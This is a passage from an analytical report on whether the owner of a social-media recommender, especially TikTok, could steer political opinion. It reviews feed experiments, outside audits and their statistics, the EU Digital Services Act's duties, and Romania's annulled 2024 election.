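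This comparison shows that a modest tilt could deliver a similar number of videos, but not that they would have a similar effect. The trial's participants had a financial reason to pay attention, and they watched the same few people repeatedly until some participants felt a personal connection. A video from a stranger in a crowded feed might have much less effect. An owner could come closer to the trial's conditions by promoting popular entertainers who occasionally express the opinion the owner wants to spread.

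Some of the trial's authors had an interest in its outcome because they worked with the programme that had trained many of the creators, although they had no access to the data. The evidence on short video is also mixed. Chmel and colleagues cite a month-long experiment with college students that found no change in attitudes.

### State broadcasters and fake accounts

Unlike the feed trials, research on foreign broadcasting covers long periods and whole communities. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) studied Russian television in Ukraine, where the signal from across the border reached only some places. In the 2014 elections, pro-Russian parties and candidates did substantially better where people could receive the signal. The broadcasts worked best on voters who already favoured Russia. Among firmly pro-Western voters, they had less effect and to some degree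 backfired.

*Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) found a stronger backlash. Many Croats near the border listened to Serbian public radio, mostly for its non-political programmes. In villages with good reception, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won more votes and offensive graffiti about Serbs was more common. The station was broadcasting to Serbs in Serbia, not trying to persuade Croats, but the result shows that exposure to another country's media can turn an audience against that country.

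Both studies relied on geography instead of random assignment, so places that received a signal may have differed from other places in ways the researchers did not measure. Listeners also knew who ran the station. Viewers of a secretly steered feed would not know who was steering it, so they might be less defensive. However, the feed's owner could only choose among what ordinary users had posted.

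In the best-known study of Russian activity on social media, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. They linked repeated surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users to what appeared in those users' feeds during the 2016 election. 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts, and most of that 1% were strong Republicans. Users saw far more posts from American politicians and news organisations than from the Russian accounts.

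That result is reassuring about outside manipulation of the kind Russia tried, but much less so about manipulation by a recommender's owner. The Russian operators had to attract an audience, and mostly reached people who already agreed with them. The owner could choose to reach undecided voters and make a message as common as domestic news.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Seven weeks of a different feed on X did not affect party loyalty, which is a stable part of many people's identity. Opinions about a recent war or a new criminal case did change. A foreign state would often care most about less settled questions like these, such as whether to send weapons to a distant country. The Ukrainian evidence suggests that propaganda mainly strengthens views people already hold firmly.

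A feed can also change which subjects people consider important without changing their position on any of them. In the X trial, people who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. A state might find this easier than persuasion, because voters could still dislike its conduct but think about it less when they vote.

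It is harder to study whether a feed changes what people think the majority believes. If everyone's feed made a fringe view look popular, some people might adopt it and others might stop arguing against it. Stray and colleagues asked participants how much support they thought there was for political violence, and the new rankings made no detectable difference to their answers. But each participant lived among people whose feeds had not changed, so conversations at work would have corrected a false impression that a platform-wide change might have reinforced.

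The same limitation affects every trial that alters one user's feed at a time. If a platform changed everyone's feed, friends would also see the new mix and pass some of it on, and creators would start making whatever the ranking rewarded. Cunningham roughly estimated that social media's total effect on hostility between American parties could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta trials would detect. Twenty times the limit of 0.03 standard deviations is 0.6, while hostility actually rose by 1.1 over about forty years.

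He doubted that the true figure was so high. Hostility had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the increase since 2014 was among people without internet access. Other countries had no similar rise. A population-wide change could also provoke resistance that a trial would miss, because journalists and rival politicians would respond to a sudden shift in public opinion.

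The trials provide little evidence that a longer campaign has a proportionally larger effect. One week of re-ranking on X warmed feelings towards the other party by about 2 degrees, while six months of different re-rankings on three platforms narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees. In the short-video trial, the effects on attitudes were smaller in January than around the election, although the treatment had continued into December. Effects may level off, or may fade without constant renewal. The clearest way for an effect to last is through the accounts people follow, which the X trial measured after only seven weeks.

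### From individual users to a whole country

No published trial has tested what happens when a state steers a large feed for years. Outsiders could not run such a trial, and an owner who ran one would have every reason to keep the results secret. Surveys link TikTok use to warmer views of China, but they cannot isolate the feed's effect because people choose how much they use the app. Any effect on Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election is also hard to isolate, because there was no unexposed electorate to compare with. Any estimate therefore has to start from the effects measured in shorter trials.

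The basic calculation is:

national shift = share of people who use the platform × average shift among them

If 60% of voters use a platform and steering moves opinion among them by one percentage point, the national total moves by 0.6 points. In a two-way election, one candidate would gain 0.6 points and the other would lose the same amount, so the gap between them would change by 1.2 points. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each, and those three states decided the presidency.

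On a lopsided issue, the same shift would hardly matter. A majority of 70 to 30 would become 69.4 to 30.6. To bring the country to an even split, the owner would have to move the platform's users by 33 points, or about 0.87 standard deviations on a bell curve, around seven times the shift on Ukraine in the X trial.

In an evenly divided country, the shift of 0.12 standard deviations found in the Ukraine result would move about 4.8% of users across the midpoint of opinion, and the national total by 2.9 points. The trial's confidence interval gives a range of 0.7 to 5 points. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the effect appeared only among people who had previously avoided the ranked feed, and most users of a large platform have been on one for years.

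The formula also assumes that light users respond as strongly as the active users researchers recruit. If half of a platform's users open it too rarely to be affected, the 0.6-point shift falls to 0.3. Many users of an app popular with young people may not vote. On the other hand, users may spread the effect by talking to people who don't use the platform.

A one-percentage-point shift on an evenly divided question is about 0.025 standard deviations, and the Meta trials could not rule out effects as large as 0.03. A steered feed could therefore decide a close election with an effect too small for most trials to detect. An investigator who waited for proof that opinions had changed would probably wait too long, and would do better to look for bias in the feed itself.

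## What tests from outside the company can detect

In an outside audit, researchers test a recommender by examining what it shows, without access to its code or internal data. Such audits can show that a feed favours one side, but rarely why. Researchers have measured a tilt towards Republican material on TikTok before the 2024 presidential election and a drift the other way a year later. They still disagree about whether the app favours Beijing.

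### How outsiders collect evidence

A sock-puppet account is a test account, usually automated, that researchers run to record what a feed shows to a given kind of user. They open new accounts, give each an age and a location, and train it by making it search for, watch or like one kind of video. They then record every video the account receives as it scrolls, and label the videos by subject and stance. Since the researchers control how the accounts differ, they can trace differences between feeds to the training or the location.

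Test accounts are hard to train. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not get noticeably partisan feeds. They had to search for partisan channels by name first, and even then only 17 of 20 passed a check that TikTok had detected their leaning. A test account also lacks friends and years of history, so its feed may differ from any real person's.

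Data donation avoids this problem, because real users give researchers the record of what a platform showed them. Zannettou and colleagues (2024), cited by Yan and Wu, analysed records from 347 TikTok users and found that following accounts and liking videos soon made feeds more uniform. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their records reflect both the recommender and their own choices. NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* describes data in which men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Donald Trump. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project that supplied the data, said it was "one of those big questions" how much of this came from the algorithm and how much from what people wanted.

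Researchers can also compare two platforms by counting posts under the same hashtag or running the same search on each. This needs few resources and no long-running accounts. But a hashtag count measures what people have posted, which may differ greatly from what the recommender shows, and a search tests a different ranking system from the one that selects posts for the main feed.

Some companies offer researchers an official interface for downloading data on public posts. Sanderson, Messing and Brennen (2025), in *Mosaics of Insight*, criticised TikTok's version because its rules on keeping data, publishing and replication conflict with normal academic practice. They also cited evidence that it leaves out some videos and engagement figures that anyone can see in the app. An auditor who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the missing videos were also absent from users' feeds.

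Twitter used to offer much more, including large random samples of public posts, but no record of who saw them. In early 2023 it cut off that access and, at about the same time, published its recommender's code. Sanderson and colleagues argue that outsiders ended up knowing far less about the platform, including about foreign influence campaigns, because they couldn't tell from the code alone what the system shows people once it runs on those people's data.

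### Does TikTok favour Beijing?

The best-known evidence that TikTok favors the Chinese government's interests comes from the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), an American research group that worked with Rutgers University. In December 2023 it compared the number of posts under matching hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. For general political and pop-culture hashtags, Instagram had roughly two posts for every one on TikTok. For subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs and Tiananmen Square, the ratio was many times higher. NCRI concluded that TikTok was probably promoting or suppressing content according to the Chinese government's interests.

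Critics, including Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, objected that Instagram is much older than TikTok. Instagram opened in 2010, while TikTok reached most countries only in 2017 and 2018. Suppose Instagram users posted about a protest 900 times in 2014 and 100 times since 2018, while TikTok users have posted about it 50 times since 2018. Instagram would have 20 times as many posts in total, but only twice as many from the years when both platforms existed.

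The platforms also have different users. TikTok's are younger on average, and the app withdrew from Hong Kong in 2020, so fewer people there could post about the protests. Each platform's users may also prefer different hashtags for the same subject. A fairer count would cover only the years when both platforms were running, include several hashtags per subject, and divide by the total number of posts on each platform. TikTok made such checks harder soon afterwards by limiting the public tool that had supplied the hashtag counts.

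These objections undermine NCRI's inference but don't show that TikTok was neutral. NCRI's researchers answered some of them with a different test. They opened new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube and searched for terms such as "Tibet" and "Tiananmen". Videos critical of the Chinese government made up a smaller share of the results on TikTok than on the other two. This is better evidence than the hashtag counts because it measures what a platform shows. It still can't separate the effect of TikTok's ranking from the effect of the supply of videos. If more people upload cheerful travel clips from Tibet to TikTok than to YouTube, a neutral search engine would return more of them on TikTok.

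The researchers also surveyed American users and found that those who spent more time on TikTok rated China's human rights record more favourably. Surveys of this kind can't isolate the feed's effect.

Mueller and Farhat, of the Internet Governance Project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reached the opposite conclusion in *TikTok and US national security* around the end of 2022. They searched TikTok by hand for subjects that the Communist Party suppresses in China, and easily found videos about Falun Gong, Taiwanese independence and protests against Xi Jinping. The top result for "Xinjiang" was about people who had died in a fire behind a locked door during a Covid lockdown, and they found only one overtly political pro-China video on that subject. They also cited a 2021 test by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, in which all 5,420 politically sensitive search terms returned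 results.

Mueller and Farhat checked whether critical videos were on the platform at all. Their presence is good evidence against blanket removal but provides little evidence about whether the platform demoted them. NCRI measured how common such videos were compared with other platforms, so NCRI and Mueller and Farhat could both be right about what they saw.

Mueller and Farhat also argued that manipulation would fail because users would leave an app that pushed party propaganda at them. That argument is persuasive for a feed full of Xi's speeches, but much less so for a small change in the mix of ordinary users' videos, which most people would have no reason to notice.

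### The 2024 presidential race

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published audit of TikTok's political content, though it studied content about American parties, not China. Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi opened 21 new accounts a week from April to November 2024, using false GPS locations and rerouted connections to make them appear to be in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos. Over the next six days, it watched up to 1,200 videos from the main feed, in batches of ten with an hour's break between them to avoid TikTok's bot detection. Neutral accounts, all in Georgia, skipped the day of partisan videos.

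Three language models read each video's transcript and voted on whether it was political and which party it helped or attacked. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that matched their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Most of the difference came from attacks. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of the partisan videos shown to Republican accounts. Videos praising the opposing party were about equally rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

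The researchers accounted for the similarity between videos in one account's feed, which many smaller audits ignore, but their data had large gaps. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that only 323 of 567 runs were usable, partly because TikTok shut down some of the accounts. The team had planned to continue past the January 2025 inauguration, but stronger bot detection ended data collection after 11 November. Only 23% of the distinct videos had English transcripts, but the team checked a large sample of the others and found a similar partisan mix.

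A skew like this could arise without anyone intending it, for example if Republican videos were more popular or more numerous. In the sample, the 50 largest Republican channels had a median of 1.2 million followers, compared with 709,000 for the 50 largest Democratic ones. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025), an analysis of 51,680 political videos, found that Republican-leaning videos got more views, while Democratic-leaning ones got more interactions.

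To test this explanation, Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 simple models of a feed that chose videos only by visible measures such as likes, comments and follower counts. All of them predicted a much smaller Republican skew than the real one. The team also found that a hidden measure of popularity could explain the result only if it differed between the parties' videos by 98 times as much as likes did.

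How much that number matters depends on how far apart the parties were on likes. If they were nearly level, 98 times the gap might not be large. Outsiders also can't see TikTok's predictions of who will finish or skip a video, and a system that relied on those predictions could favour angry videos that people watch to the end without liking.

The 2025 version of the paper described a significant "Republican bias" in TikTok's algorithm. The version published in *Nature* described a skew and said the data could not show whether algorithmic rules, the supply of videos or something else had caused it. Dolan (2026) reports in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that the researchers also said they had tested only new accounts and had measured what those accounts saw, not what anyone came to believe.

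### How quickly findings go out of date

A later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found nearly the reverse. On US politics, its test accounts' feeds drifted towards left-leaning videos, and the researchers suggested that events in the country might be the reason. They ran 68 accounts through American connections, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. Directed by a language model, the accounts watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched their assigned interests, such as vaccines or right-wing politics, and skipped the rest.

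The two audits aren't directly comparable, because the later one used TikTok's website and kept training its accounts throughout, while the 2024 audit stopped training its accounts after a day. ByteDance owned the American app during both the 2024 audit and the September 2025 tests, so if the tilt did reverse, it reversed without a change of owner. Anyone who finds a different tilt under the new owners will therefore have to rule out the news, the season and the method before attributing the difference to the sale.

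Some of the instability comes from the audits themselves. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and Skurla (2025) tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet tests. They had to adapt the methods because the platform had changed, and they found that the results of one-off audits often held only for a short time. The code released with *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) comes with a warning that TikTok's frequent updates may stop it from working.

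This matters more for enforcement than for science. If a regulator accuses a company in March based on an audit from the previous October, the company will say that its system has changed since then, and it may be telling the truth. Regular audits using the same method would show whether a tilt persisted and when it began.

To learn whether the January 2026 change of ownership affected the American feed, researchers would need matching accounts on both sides of the date. They would also need the same accounts in another English-speaking country where ByteDance still ran the recommender. The estimate would be:

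effect of the change = (US tilt after − US tilt before) − (other country's tilt after − other country's tilt before)

Subtracting the other country's change removes shifts that affected TikTok everywhere, such as a new video format, but not the effect of a purely American news event. The tests by Pecher and colleagues can't be used for this comparison, although they took place on two dates, because the January accounts trained on both left-wing and right-wing videos, while the September accounts each trained on one side.

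Outsiders can audit the ranking of comments as well as the main feed. Yan and Wu compared the comments that left-leaning, right-leaning and untrained accounts saw under 65 politically neutral videos in April 2025. The accounts saw almost the same comments, but the order differed strongly on a quarter of the videos. The researchers found only preliminary evidence that the order favoured an account's own side on some videos.

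### How many videos a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one side's share of videos on an issue has fallen from 50% to 45%. In the exposure formula used earlier, this corresponds to cutting the weight of that side's videos by about 18%. The auditor compares two groups of videos, for example from before and after a suspected change, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The auditor also wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of relevant videos needed in each group is:

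n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.45:

n = 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

If only 1% of the videos in a feed concern the issue, the accounts must watch about 156,000 videos per group. Detecting a bigger tilt, such as the shift from 50% to 60% in the earlier example, would take only 384 relevant videos per group, which means watching about 38,000. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

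The formula treats every video as an independent draw, which is too optimistic. Once an account has watched a few videos from one side, the recommender sends it more of them. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by:

1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the number of relevant videos per account, and ρ measures how alike videos from the same account are, from 0 (no more alike than videos from different accounts) to 1 (identical). The accounts in the 2024 audit received about 880 recommendations each. At 1% relevance, that is about 9 relevant videos per account. If ρ were 0.1, the auditor would need 1.8 times as many videos as at ρ = 0, or about 281,000 per group. Ibrahim and colleagues collected 284,093 in their whole study.

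Running the same accounts for longer helps less than opening new ones. When ρ is 0.1, one account provides at most as much information as 10 independent videos, however long it runs. The auditor therefore needs hundreds of accounts, which the platform may be trying to find and close. Ge, Gautam and colleagues used about 200 accounts during the same election in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (2026).

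These numbers help explain why the evidence on American parties is stronger than the evidence on Beijing. An account trained on party politics sees many political videos but may see very few about Taiwan. If one video in a thousand were relevant, the basic requirement would rise to 1.56 million videos per group. Researchers can avoid this problem by searching for the subject, as NCRI did, but searches don't test the feed that most people watch.

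An auditor who doesn't know which subject a state cares about has to test many. With 20 subjects and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the auditor should expect one false alarm on average even if the feed has not changed. A stricter threshold would make false alarms less likely, but the auditor would need a larger sample to detect real shifts as reliably. A negative result doesn't rule out a shift, because a test with 80% power misses one in five real shifts of the size it was designed to detect.

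### Auditing a feed against a baseline

All these tests need something to compare the feed with. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes that the regulator define the comparison in advance. Each rule would require the recommender to behave similarly for both users in every pair on a list. For example, medical advice about COVID-19 should be similar for left-leaning and right-leaning users. The users can be hypothetical, so the auditor needs no personal data.

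The regulator specifies the pairs, an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and a family of statistical models that might describe a feed. For each pair, the auditor runs the recommender for both users and gets two feeds of m items. The auditor then estimates the model's parameters from each feed, written θ̂ and θ̂′. The platform fails if:

(θ̂ − θ̂′)ᵀ I(θ̂) (θ̂ − θ̂′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

The left side is the squared distance between the two estimates, weighted by the Fisher information I(θ̂) so that parameters count for more when they can be estimated precisely from the feed. The right side is a threshold from a standard statistical table for r parameters, and it falls as the feeds get longer.

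In the simplest case, the only parameter is the share of items favouring one side. If that share is about half and ε is 5%, two feeds of 100 relevant items each fail the test when their shares differ by about 14 percentage points or more. With 1,560 relevant items each, they fail when the difference is about 3.5 points or more.

Cen and Shah proved that, for long enough feeds, the audit wrongly fails a compliant platform with probability at most ε for each pair of feeds. When there is a single parameter, it is also the most powerful unbiased test, which roughly means that no other fair test would catch more violations. They aimed to protect people's decisions. The estimate behaves like the beliefs of a hypothetical "most gullible user", who takes everything in the feed at face value. If even this user would form indistinguishable beliefs from both feeds, more sceptical users should too.

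The proof assumes that the items in a feed are independent draws from a model in the chosen family. Real feeds break this assumption, since recommenders space out similar videos and learn from each response. The guarantee also only limits false accusations, so the test can miss real differences. A platform whose two 100-item feeds differed by 10 points would normally pass.

The choice of comparison matters even more when the owner is hostile. If the owner demoted videos about Taiwan for everybody, left-leaning and right-leaning users would see equally few of them, and the platform would pass a test that compared the two groups. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) suggested comparing each user's feed with a baseline feed of material the user had agreed to see, such as a random selection of posts from accounts they follow. That comparison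 could catch the demotion. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) also uses filtered and reference feeds.

A baseline drawn from the accounts a user follows suits older kinds of social network. On TikTok, most recommended videos come from strangers and a new user follows nobody, so the regulator would have to choose another baseline and justify it. It could use a random sample of all eligible videos, but that sample would be full of videos nobody wants to watch. If the owner had already removed a subject from the eligible pool, that subject would also be missing from the sample.

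The platform would also supply both feeds to the auditor. That is reasonable for a company that might break a rule through carelessness, but a company acting for a hostile state could run an unmanipulated copy of its recommender for the auditor. An auditor could check the supplied feeds against feeds donated by real users, and the company would then have to fake the donated feeds too or risk a visible mismatch.

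Even when the feeds are genuine, the formula lets a platform pass with a larger difference in the average if it makes the feeds more varied, because more varied feeds have lower Fisher information. Cen and Shah welcomed this as a reason for platforms to show people more diverse material, but an owner could also use the added variety to hide a political tilt.

### From a skewed feed to a state's order

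People often confuse three different conclusions: that a feed is skewed, that its owner caused the skew, and that a state ordered it. News coverage can add a fourth, that the skew decided an election. IBTimes UK's *'The Election Was Rigged'* (2026) covered the *Nature* audit with a headline that algorithms had "Pushed Trump to Victory". The researchers had measured what test accounts saw and had no data on votes or on anyone's intentions.

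An auditor can establish a skew with outside data by stating the baseline for comparison. If 60% of uploaded videos favour one party and 60% of the videos in the feed do too, the feed is uneven but reflects supply. If viewers finish that party's videos more often, a feed in which 70% favour it might reflect demand. The Republican tilt in 2024 was larger than visible popularity could explain, so it is a real finding about the feed.

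It is much harder to show that the owner caused the skew on purpose, because ordinary ranking also produces political tilts. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* notes that the 2024 team had earlier found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's American recommendations. Few people would take that skew as proof that Google was deliberately helping the Democrats.

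An abrupt drop in recommendations of one subject would point more strongly to the owner if it affected all kinds of accounts at once, with no similar drop in uploads, in viewer interest or on other platforms. Such a drop would be hard to attribute to users, as was the narrow range of outlets on Yandex's homepage. But even an abrupt change can be an accident. In 2020 TikTok apologised for what it called a glitch affecting Black Lives Matter hashtags, and a glitch can look the same from outside as a deliberate block.

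A feed's contents don't show who, if anyone, ordered a tilt, so the audit can't tell whether it came from a state's demand, from managers guessing what the state wanted, or from the company's own interests. Trump opposed banning TikTok during the 2024 campaign, which would have given the company a commercial reason to favour him without any instruction from Beijing. That motive is not evidence that the company did favour him.

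A skew alone should change an investigator's mind only a little. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a state is steering the feed, and that a skew of the observed kind would appear 60% of the time with steering and 30% of the time without it. Finding the skew doubles the odds of steering from 1:19 to 2:19, which raises the probability to about 9.5%. A pattern that was equally likely under steering, but that ordinary ranking would produce only 1% of the time, would raise it to about 76%. Investigators therefore gain most by looking for patterns that rarely have an innocent cause.

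Even then, a court would need messages, logs, witnesses or intelligence in addition to the 76% before it could attribute an order to a government. A law that punished only state-ordered manipulation would therefore be almost impossible to enforce with outside audits. Audits would be useful from the start if the law instead required the company to explain and correct an unexpected skew, because the regulator would have to prove only what the feed had shown.

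## Legal duties on platforms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most developed attempt to hold a company accountable for its recommender without changing the company's ownership. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these platforms alongside a national regulator in the country where each is based. TikTok has 135.9 million EU users and X has 115.1 million, according to the Commission's list of enforcement actions. Both have their European base in Ireland.

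The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, describe their ranking, undergo audits and hand over data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to do so. The Act doesn't ban a political tilt in itself, but if an owner secretly buried videos about Taiwan, the Commission could pursue the company for misdescribing its ranking or ignoring a risk to public debate, without having to prove that Beijing gave the order.

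### Assessing and reducing risks

Under Article 34, the company itself must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The final text from the Council of the European Union lists harm to elections, civic debate and public security among these risks. The company must consider its recommender, its moderation and any "intentional manipulation" of the service. The law's examples of manipulation are fake accounts and automated activity, which usually come from outsiders. The phrase is broad enough to cover manipulation by the company's own staff, but few companies would name their owner as a threat in their own assessment.

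The Commission and the national regulator receive the assessment and can ask for the supporting documents, which the company must keep for at least three years. The company may remove confidential material from the public version. An honest assessment could show a regulator where the recommender is vulnerable. If the company were dishonest, the assessment would reveal little by itself, but investigators could later check the company's written account against its logs.

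Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has found. Its suggested measures include changing the recommender and supervising internal processes more closely. The Commission could argue, for example, that a platform whose staff can promote videos by hand should log every promotion in a record the owner can't edit. This would make it harder for the owner to hide manipulation, but the article does not specifically require such a log.

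The company must also have compliance officers who are independent of its operations and report directly to its top management. They can be removed only with top management's approval, which protects a compliance chief better against a head of engineering than against the owner.

### Describing the ranking and offering another one

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. If users can choose between rankings, the option to switch must be easy to reach from the feed. A regulator who reads the description learns only what the company chose to disclose. If the company secretly multiplied the ranking scores of some political posts, the description would be false. That would matter once someone had found the multiplier, but it wouldn't help anyone find it.

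Article 38 also requires the largest platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. The owner could tilt that version too. But people in the same place should see much the same items in it, whatever they watched before, so an auditor would need fewer test accounts to notice a change. A careful owner would therefore tilt only the personalised feed.

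Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules must tell the person who posted it and give a reason. Had this applied in 2019, TikTok would probably have had to notify people whose protest videos its moderators kept out of the main feed, but an owner acting in secret would not send the notices.

### Audits and access to data

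Under Article 37, the company must hire an outside firm each year to check whether it has met its duties. The auditors can see all relevant data, enter the premises and question staff. They can't sell the company related non-audit services in the year before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years running, or accept a fee that depends on the result. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* adds rules on selecting auditors, obtaining evidence and choosing methods.

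The auditors' opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the company has a month to set out what it will do about the auditors' recommendations, and it may reject them if it gives reasons. The regulator receives both the audit report and the company's response.

Such an audit could find a list of suppressed subjects that no outsider could see. But the auditors would have to look in the right settings file, and they must also check many other duties, from handling complaints to labelling advertisements. If they can't examine something, they must say so and explain why. A regulator worried about the owner should read those explanations closely, because a refusal to open the promotion logs would be more informative than favourable findings.

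Article 40 gives regulators a more direct route. They can demand data and make the company explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. They could use this power to find out who can change the ranking. If the company gives incorrect or misleading information, the DSA allows a separate fine of up to 1% of turnover.

Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also use Article 40 to obtain non-public data for studying systemic risks. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. *The Legal Significance of Independent Research Based on Article 40 DSA* points out that platforms previously had no legal obligation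 to share anything they wished to withhold.

The duty to give researchers access to data is the most likely of these duties to expose bias in the recommender. With records of how often the system showed each video, researchers could compare the feed with what people had uploaded, without running hundreds of test accounts. They would still need to choose the right subject to examine and check the company's records against feeds donated by users.

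Article 39 also requires a public, searchable archive of advertisements that shows who paid for each one and whom it targeted. This helps against a foreign state that buys advertisements openly or through a front company. The archive would not include a video that TikTok's own staff had manually boosted, because nobody bought the promotion.

### Emergency powers

Yearly reports are too slow for a war or a disputed election. Article 36 therefore lets the Commission act in a crisis, which the law defines as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health. A board of national regulators must first recommend it. The Commission can order a platform to assess whether it is contributing to the threat, take measures against any contribution it finds, and report back. An order lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. DSA Observatory's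 *The DSA’s crisis approach* describes the mechanism as "hastily-added".

Under a crisis order, the company chooses the measures. This makes sense when outsiders are flooding the platform with false reports, because the company's engineers know best how to stop them. But if the company is causing the problem on its owner's orders, the Commission would be relying on it to choose measures against its own conduct. The Commission could ask the company to reconsider its measures, but the owner could use this process to delay effective action for much of a three-month order. The Commission's enforcement list, which runs to 6 November 2026, contains no crisis decision.

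### Romania's annulled election

The DSA's biggest election test was in Romania. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Videos promoting him had spread widely on TikTok in the weeks before the vote.

On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis released summaries of the intelligence services' findings. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in supporting Georgescu about two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of these had been created in 2016 and had done little before then. According to the summaries, intermediaries had also paid influencers to post videos that indirectly promoted him, and one TikTok user had given about $381,000 to accounts involved in the campaign. Two days later, with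 the runoff due on 8 December and Romanians abroad already voting, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

The campaign allegedly manipulated TikTok's recommender from outside, which would not have needed any help from the platform's owner, ByteDance. On a network that relies on followers, a fake account first has to attract an audience. Sanderson and colleagues explain that TikTok decides what to show people partly from other users' signals. If coordinated accounts watch, like and comment on a video, the recommender may treat their activity as real interest and show the video to ordinary Romanians, whose reactions then spread it further. Sanderson and colleagues called the campaign Russian-sponsored but said there was no evidence that China had acted on Russia's behalf.

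The Commission moved quickly at first, asking TikTok for information on 29 November and ordering it on 5 December to preserve evidence. The order covered data on risks to national elections in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025, according to European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 17 December, after studying classified documents from Romania. The proceedings concern whether TikTok did enough to limit the risk. It could have failed to do so regardless of whether the people behind the accounts worked for Russia, a Romanian party or themselves.

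Who they worked for is still in dispute. The released summaries compared the methods with Russian operations elsewhere but gave no direct proof that Russia had ordered or paid for this one. Russia and Georgescu denied it. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a pro-European party then in government. The party denied meaning to promote Georgescu. If the report was right, part of what looked like a foreign operation began as a domestic campaign that went wrong or was hijacked, though this would not explain the thousands of coordinated accounts.

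DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that TikTok said it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024. This is good evidence that covert campaigns existed, but it doesn't show who paid for them or how many votes they changed. Sanderson and colleagues warned that people might be exaggerating the platform's effect on the election result, as they thought people had done with Russia's activity in the 2016 American election.

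The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises European governments, said in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone. Romania reran the election in May 2025. The electoral authorities had barred Georgescu from running, and Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won.

The criminal cases against Georgescu are unlikely to settle who ran the TikTok campaign, because they are about other things. In August 2026 the High Court cleared the way for his trial with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). Prosecutors say the two men discussed a plan to turn protests in Bucharest violent after the annulment (Mediafax, 2026, *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins*). That trial was still under way on 2 December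 (Buciu, 2026, *Călin Georgescu a ajuns la Curtea de Apel București*). In November prosecutors also charged Georgescu with a €1.1 million fraud against a businessman (Reuters, 2026, *Romanian prosecutors indict former presidential frontrunner on fraud charges*).

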